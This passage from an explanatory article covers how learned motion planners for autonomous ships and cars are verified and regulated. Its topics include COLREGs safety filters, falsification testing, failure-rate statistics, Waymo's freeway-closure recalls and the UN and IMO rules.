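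Finally, the formal rules are only a version of the COLREGs. When a stand-on vessel in a crossing acts early because the other vessel is failing to give way, the COLREGs require it to avoid turning to port, if it can, for a vessel on its port side. But steering behind that vessel means turning to port. If the other crew then belatedly turns to starboard, as they should, the ships may turn towards each other. This problem would rarely appear in the tests, because the other vessel kept nearly the same course and speed throughout.

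### How realistic is the simulation?

The guarantee holds only on the open sea and with perfect measurements of the other vessel's movements. Even a 3-degree error in the measured course of a vessel moving at 5 metres per second puts its predicted position off by about 80 metres after five minutes.

The simulated ship also turns too easily. It reaches its full turning rate instantly and never slides sideways, and there is no wind or current. A later study from the same group, *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025), limits how quickly the turning rate can change. With that limit, a ship that starts on a straight course turns only about 11 degrees in the first 40 seconds and needs about 53 seconds to reach the required 20. That ship could not perform the manoeuvres in the crossing example, so its filter would have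 to start earlier or allow more time.

Another simplification is that the other vessel never reacts. This tests whether the ship copes with a crew that fails to give way, but not with one that turns late or the wrong way. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) describes simulated vessels that react to one another and follow the rules, which would make the test more realistic.

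### Searching for encounters that make the agent fail

Müller and colleagues searched for encounters in which the current agent breaks a give-way rule and added these to its training, rather than filtering its actions. This is called falsification. For each new encounter, a program tries up to 320 ways for the other vessel to move. The other vessel must obey the rules itself, so that any violation is the agent's fault.

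The search must measure how close the agent came to breaking a rule, as well as whether it broke one. Müller and colleagues therefore give each rule a margin, measured roughly in seconds, that becomes negative when the agent breaks the rule. The program changes the other vessel's movements to reduce this margin.

They compared agents trained this way with ordinary PPO agents, using 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 found by the search. An agent that never gets into an encounter complies trivially, so the compliance figures below include only encounters where a give-way rule applied.

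| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, random encounters | 78.3% | 89–90% |
| Compliance, encounters found by the search | 35.9% | 72–73% |
| Goals reached, random encounters | 75.1% | 44–47% |

The ordinary agents looked fairly reliable until they faced encounters designed to expose their weaknesses. The comparison on those encounters is biased towards the other agents, which had trained on the collections that the test encounters came from. Even so, the other agents broke the rules in more than a quarter of the test encounters. They also reached far fewer goals than the ordinary agents in random encounters, partly because they made wider turns to stay clear.

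A compliance rate for an agent without a filter means little unless we know which encounters it was tested in. A verified agent should obey the formal rules in any encounter that meets the assumptions, as long as the filter can find a permitted action. But its record of no collisions comes from randomly constructed encounters, as does the ordinary agents' figure of 78.3 per cent. Searching for movements that defeat the emergency controller would be a much stronger test of whether the verified agent avoids collisions.

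Müller and colleagues suggest combining their training with a filter. They list two improvements such a filter would need: a fallback controller backed by a proof, and a way to check continuous steering and acceleration instead of a short list of actions.

### Three ships can make the rules contradictory

Both experiments involve only two vessels because the COLREGs assign duties to pairs of vessels. With a third vessel, a ship can have conflicting duties. For example, a ship that is being overtaken must hold its course and speed, but if another vessel is crossing from starboard, it must also turn to starboard.

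If Krasowski and Althoff's filter ran once for each vessel, the first check would allow only holding course and the second would allow only large turns to starboard, so no action would pass both. More computing power wouldn't help, because the rules conflict.

A ship may have to give way to one vessel while keeping its course and speed for another that is overtaking it. Under the COLREGs, avoiding a collision matters more than following the other rules exactly, but they don't specify which of these two duties to break. Many existing systems put giving way first. That is sensible if the overtaking vessel is passing on the port side, but if it is passing close on the starboard side, the ship would turn into its path.

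The international safety code for autonomous ships, adopted in 2026, requires these ships to comply with the COLREGs, according to *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026). The paper, whose co-authors include Krasowski and Althoff, proposes a way to handle several vessels without RL.

In Lercher and colleagues' method, each vessel has a list of possible routes and speeds. It ranks the outcomes by collisions first, then by its give-way and stand-on duties, which count equally. A program looks for combinations of plans in which no vessel could do better by changing only its own plan. One encounter between three ships had 102 such combinations, so even ships that all respect the rules need some way to agree on one. The ships therefore exchange proposed plans and choose the combination that breaks the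 rules least overall.

They tested this on seven simulated encounters with two to four vessels. No vessels collided, but the chosen plans broke 13 duties, all in the five encounters with three or more vessels. A program checked each violation and found no case where the vessel could have done better on that duty without doing worse on another of equal or greater importance. In the crossing and overtaking example, the chosen plans satisfied every duty to give way but broke two duties to stand on.

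This lets an investigator tell an unavoidable violation from a careless one, which a single reward score can't do. But the method requires every vessel to take part and to commit to its whole route before the encounter begins. It would not cover a fishing boat whose crew never exchanges plans. Lercher and colleagues want to extend the method so that ships can revise their plans during an encounter.

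They also show how regulators could fill the gap in the rules, for example by stating that the duty to give way always takes priority over the duty to stand on. A filter for several vessels would then have a clear requirement to check. It would still need to predict other vessels' movements better than Krasowski and Althoff's filter, which assumes that a vessel with right of way holds its course. That assumption did not hold in one of the three-ship encounters, where every ship had right of way over one of the others and all three turned.

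## How much evidence is needed before a learned planner can be deployed?

A safety proof is valid only while its assumptions hold, so developers also have to test the whole system. A long run of tests without a failure is some evidence of safety, but the true failure rate could still be higher than most people expect.

Suppose a planner has the same probability $p$ of failing in each test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all $N$ of them is $(1-p)^N$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for $p$:

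$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in 20.

A perfect record in the 600 simulated ship encounters gives an upper bound of 0.5 per cent on the failure rate. For the 49 encounters from recorded traffic, the bound is 6 per cent. A ship that had one such encounter a week and failed in 0.5 per cent of them would have a collision about once every four years.

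The tests also have to resemble the conditions of use and be independent of one another. Running the same 600 encounters ten times doesn't reduce the bound to 0.05 per cent, because a planner that handles an encounter once will probably handle it again.

Developers can also mislead themselves by testing new versions of a planner until one gets a perfect record. A planner that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If a team tries 20 versions that all have this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes all 300 tests is about 64 per cent.

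### How far would a car have to drive?

Road deaths are so rare that the same arithmetic requires very long test drives. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

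A death during the test doesn't prove that the cars are worse than people, but it increases the distance needed. The same method gives these figures:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Even 275 million miles would show only that the death rate is unlikely to be above that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. An estimate that precise requires observing about 96 deaths, which is a good reason to look for other kinds of evidence.

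Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles in the RAND report, so driving 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a planner matches the human rate. A low injury rate is encouraging evidence about deaths, but it can't replace a count of deaths, because a planner could be very good at avoiding minor crashes in slow traffic and still handle a rare high-speed emergency badly.

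### Why a software update weakens old evidence

Those miles are evidence about the software that drove them. If RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars got new software every month, each version would cover only about 1.8 million miles. A month without a death would rule out only death rates above about 150 times the human rate.

Old results still have some value after an update, but how much depends on what changed. If engineers alter a hand-written rule for parking, they can often show that the change never affects motorway driving, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in any situation, as happened with Guan and Li's retrained planner.

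Developers can rerun recorded scenes with the new version, compare its decisions with the old version's, and release it to a few cars first. These checks catch many new faults. But to count the old version's miles as evidence about the new one, developers also have to argue that the update made nothing worse in situations the checks didn't cover.

### Concentrating tests on dangerous moments

Most miles are uneventful and show little about how a car handles danger. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used RL to train the surrounding traffic to challenge the car under test. The other vehicles behave normally most of the time, but at critical moments a trained network makes some of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in too close.

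This task is hard for ordinary RL because crashes are rare even in simulation, so almost all the training data come from moments when the other vehicles' actions don't matter. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and connected the critical ones. Gigaflow discards uninformative samples for a similar reason, although it trains the car's own driving rather than the other vehicles'.

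A test full of aggressive drivers would make any car look dangerous, so the researchers have to correct the crash rate. They do this with importance sampling, which gives each crash a weight according to how much more common the test made it:

$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is everything the other vehicles did in encounter $i$. That behaviour has probability $p$ in ordinary traffic and $q$ in the test. The value $c_i$ is 1 if the car crashed and 0 if it didn't.

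Suppose drivers normally cut in dangerously once in 100,000 encounters, and the car crashes in 5 per cent of those cases. It would crash once in 2 million ordinary encounters. If a test raises the rate of dangerous cut-ins to one in ten encounters, 1,000 encounters will produce about 100 cut-ins and five crashes. Each crash gets a weight of one in 10,000, because the test made cut-ins 10,000 times as common. The estimate is again one crash in 2 million ordinary encounters, but the test took only 1,000.

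Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on a highway test track and an urban one. The other vehicles were simulated, and a computer fed their positions to the car's driving system, so their attacks on the car put nobody in danger. The researchers report that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

The estimate is unbiased (correct on average over repeated tests) only if $q$ is above zero for every encounter that could occur in ordinary traffic and end in a crash. If the test traffic never brakes suddenly in a tunnel, the estimate will omit crashes caused by such braking, however long the test runs.

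The ordinary probabilities $p$, which come from a model based on recorded driving, also have to be right. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as they do in the model, the car in the example will crash ten times as often as the test predicts. The method reduces the miles the tested car has to drive, but it still needs a lot of data about how people drive.

Müller and colleagues instead search for encounters that make a ship agent break the rules. This finds faults efficiently, but it can't give a failure rate for ordinary voyages because it doesn't account for how likely each encounter is. A developer would want both kinds of test, one to find faults and the other to estimate how often they would cause failures.

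### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough for a direct comparison with human drivers, at least for injuries. In June, Waymo (2026) published an analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles in five areas, up to the end of March. It compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period:

| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
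| Serious or fatal injury | 94% fewer |
| Airbag deployed | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 82% fewer |

The figures include all crashes regardless of fault, so Waymo can't improve them by attributing crashes to other drivers. In September, with the total at 270 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists. It estimated that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes.

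If the overall reduction in injury crashes was still 82 per cent, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes over that distance, compared with about 185 for Waymo's cars. Random variation in a count of 185 could only move the reduction to between about 79 and 85 per cent, so it can't explain the difference. A poorly chosen human benchmark could explain some of it.

Some outside evidence supports these results. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* describes an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, which found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles had tripled the previous year as Waymo put more cars on the road.

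The human benchmark has limits. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark on Waymo's safety data page covers surface streets but not freeways. It is also an average over all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a modern car.

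The record is much weaker on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a precise comparison. RAND's similar figure of 275 million applies to miles driven without a death by a system whose safety doesn't change, whereas Waymo has updated its software many times. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles in the three months between the two reports. At that pace, a single version would need about 16 months to reach 275 million.

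### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. The company described the first incidents in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The later dates come from press reports and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars.

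| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | The vehicles receive new software, and freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
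| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars in the spring incidents may have failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of it. The new software was supposed to recognise closures better, give them more priority and slow the car down if it might already be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for its remote staff to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

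Holt (2026) reported at the end of July, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, that Waymo's cars were returning to freeways. Between 1 October and 9 November, the cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), the three entries on 9 November came three days after Waymo had changed where its cars could operate to keep them away from freeway closures.

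The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective work after May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended its freeway rides in every other market, but kept testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

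The suspension was still in place at the end of the month. Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that a new recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles and that the company had no final fix. The interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV's restriction lasts until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work.

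Neither the recall reports nor the press coverage attributes these incidents to RL. A badly weighted reward could lead a car to rank hazards in the wrong order, but so could an engineer's mistake in a hand-written planner. If the car didn't recognise the closure, the fault lies in perception. Because Waymo combines RL with other methods, outsiders can't trace the incidents to any one of them.

### How can a car with a good average have a recurring fault?

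Waymo said that none of the 11 autumn entries caused a collision or an injury. So they did not affect the crash figures, even though a car at speed among road workers is dangerous. Eleven entries are also too few to show that the danger was small. Even if they were independent, each could have had up to a 24 per cent chance of a collision.

The entries were also rare for the distance driven. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's fleet would have covered about 22 million miles in those 40 days, or 2 million per entry. A test drive of 100,000 miles would most likely have included none.

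The entries were not independent either. Seven cars made the same mistake on 18 May, and three made it on each of two days in November. Human drivers misread a confusing row of cones in different ways, and some notice the mistake of the driver ahead, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat an error for as long as the cones stay there. A million miles from one fleet can therefore contain much less information about rare situations than a million miles from a million different drivers.

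To show that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000 after the June fix, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent closures without an entry. Driving past the same cones 3,000 times would not be enough. Feng and colleagues' method wouldn't help much unless someone included closed lanes in the test, because its trained vehicles challenge the car by how they drive.

Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then set off again before the lights went out. It had already updated the software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

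Experts disagree less than expected about these events. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, who considers automated vehicles safer than human drivers but says they often can't understand context. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the restriction as firmer than earlier responses.

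Someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi on a city street has good reason to care about the average safety record. A regulator also has to protect the workers on a closed freeway, whose risk barely affects that average. So the DMV seems justified in stopping the cars from driving where the fault occurs and leaving them running elsewhere.

### What the rules for cars require

US regulators mostly act on faults after they appear. Federal law doesn't require a driverless system to pass a government safety test before it goes on sale or into service, but manufacturers must recall systems that have safety defects. California also requires a permit, which the DMV can restrict. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can regain access to freeways. The DMV hasn't publicly stated a pass mark, such as a number of closures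 the cars must handle without a mistake.

Many other countries approve vehicles before sale, using regulations agreed at the United Nations. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping. It uses a model of an attentive human driver to determine which collisions such a system should prevent when another car cuts in. The modelled driver takes 0.75 seconds to start braking once the danger is clear. This gives engineers an exact standard, but only for a small part of driving.

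A broader regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote at the UN's vehicle-regulation forum in June 2026. The draft would require these systems to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. A manufacturer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Authorities would audit the company's safety management, check the system in track and road tests, and receive reports on its performance after release.

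The draft applies to the complete driving system, so a learned planner has to meet the same requirements as a hand-written one. Some of these are harder for a learned planner to meet. A manufacturer that relies on simulated tests must show that the simulator is accurate enough for the purpose, which is difficult because nobody can predict exactly how pedestrians will react to a car. If the policy also trained in that simulator, it could learn a dangerous habit from an error in the simulation, and tests with the same error could fail to reveal it.

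Another UN rule, Regulation 156, requires the manufacturer to assess whether a software update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new approval. Cars that retrained their own planners overnight would be very hard to fit into this system, because each would soon have software that nobody had assessed.

The United States doesn't take part in the UN system of approval before sale, so it would have to write its own rule before the UN's requirements for automated driving applied there.

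### What the code for ships requires

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its safety code for autonomous ships in 2026. The code covers cargo ships and isn't binding, so each country can choose whether to apply it to ships under its flag. The COLREGs remain binding either way. The IMO plans to use experience with the code to write a mandatory version, which it aims to adopt by 2030 and bring into force in 2032.

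The code sets goals and leaves designers to show how their ship meets them. The operator has to carry out a risk assessment and define an operational envelope, the conditions in which each automated function may run. The ship needs a fallback state for when it leaves those conditions or a system fails. A human master, who can be ashore, remains responsible for the ship and must be able to intervene.

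Like the UN draft for cars, the code has no special test for a policy trained by RL. For an agent like Krasowski and Althoff's, the envelope would have to reflect the assumptions behind the agent's guarantee, such as that only one other vessel is present. If a second other vessel appeared on the radar, the ship would be outside the envelope and would need a safe response.

Meeting the requirement for human intervention also depends on timing. A master ashore who gets a warning ten minutes before a possible collision can study the situation and choose a manoeuvre. If the agent hands over control only when it can't find a safe action, a large ship may already be too close to turn away. To show that the master can intervene, the operator would have to test how early the system detects that it needs help, as well as how well it steers without help.
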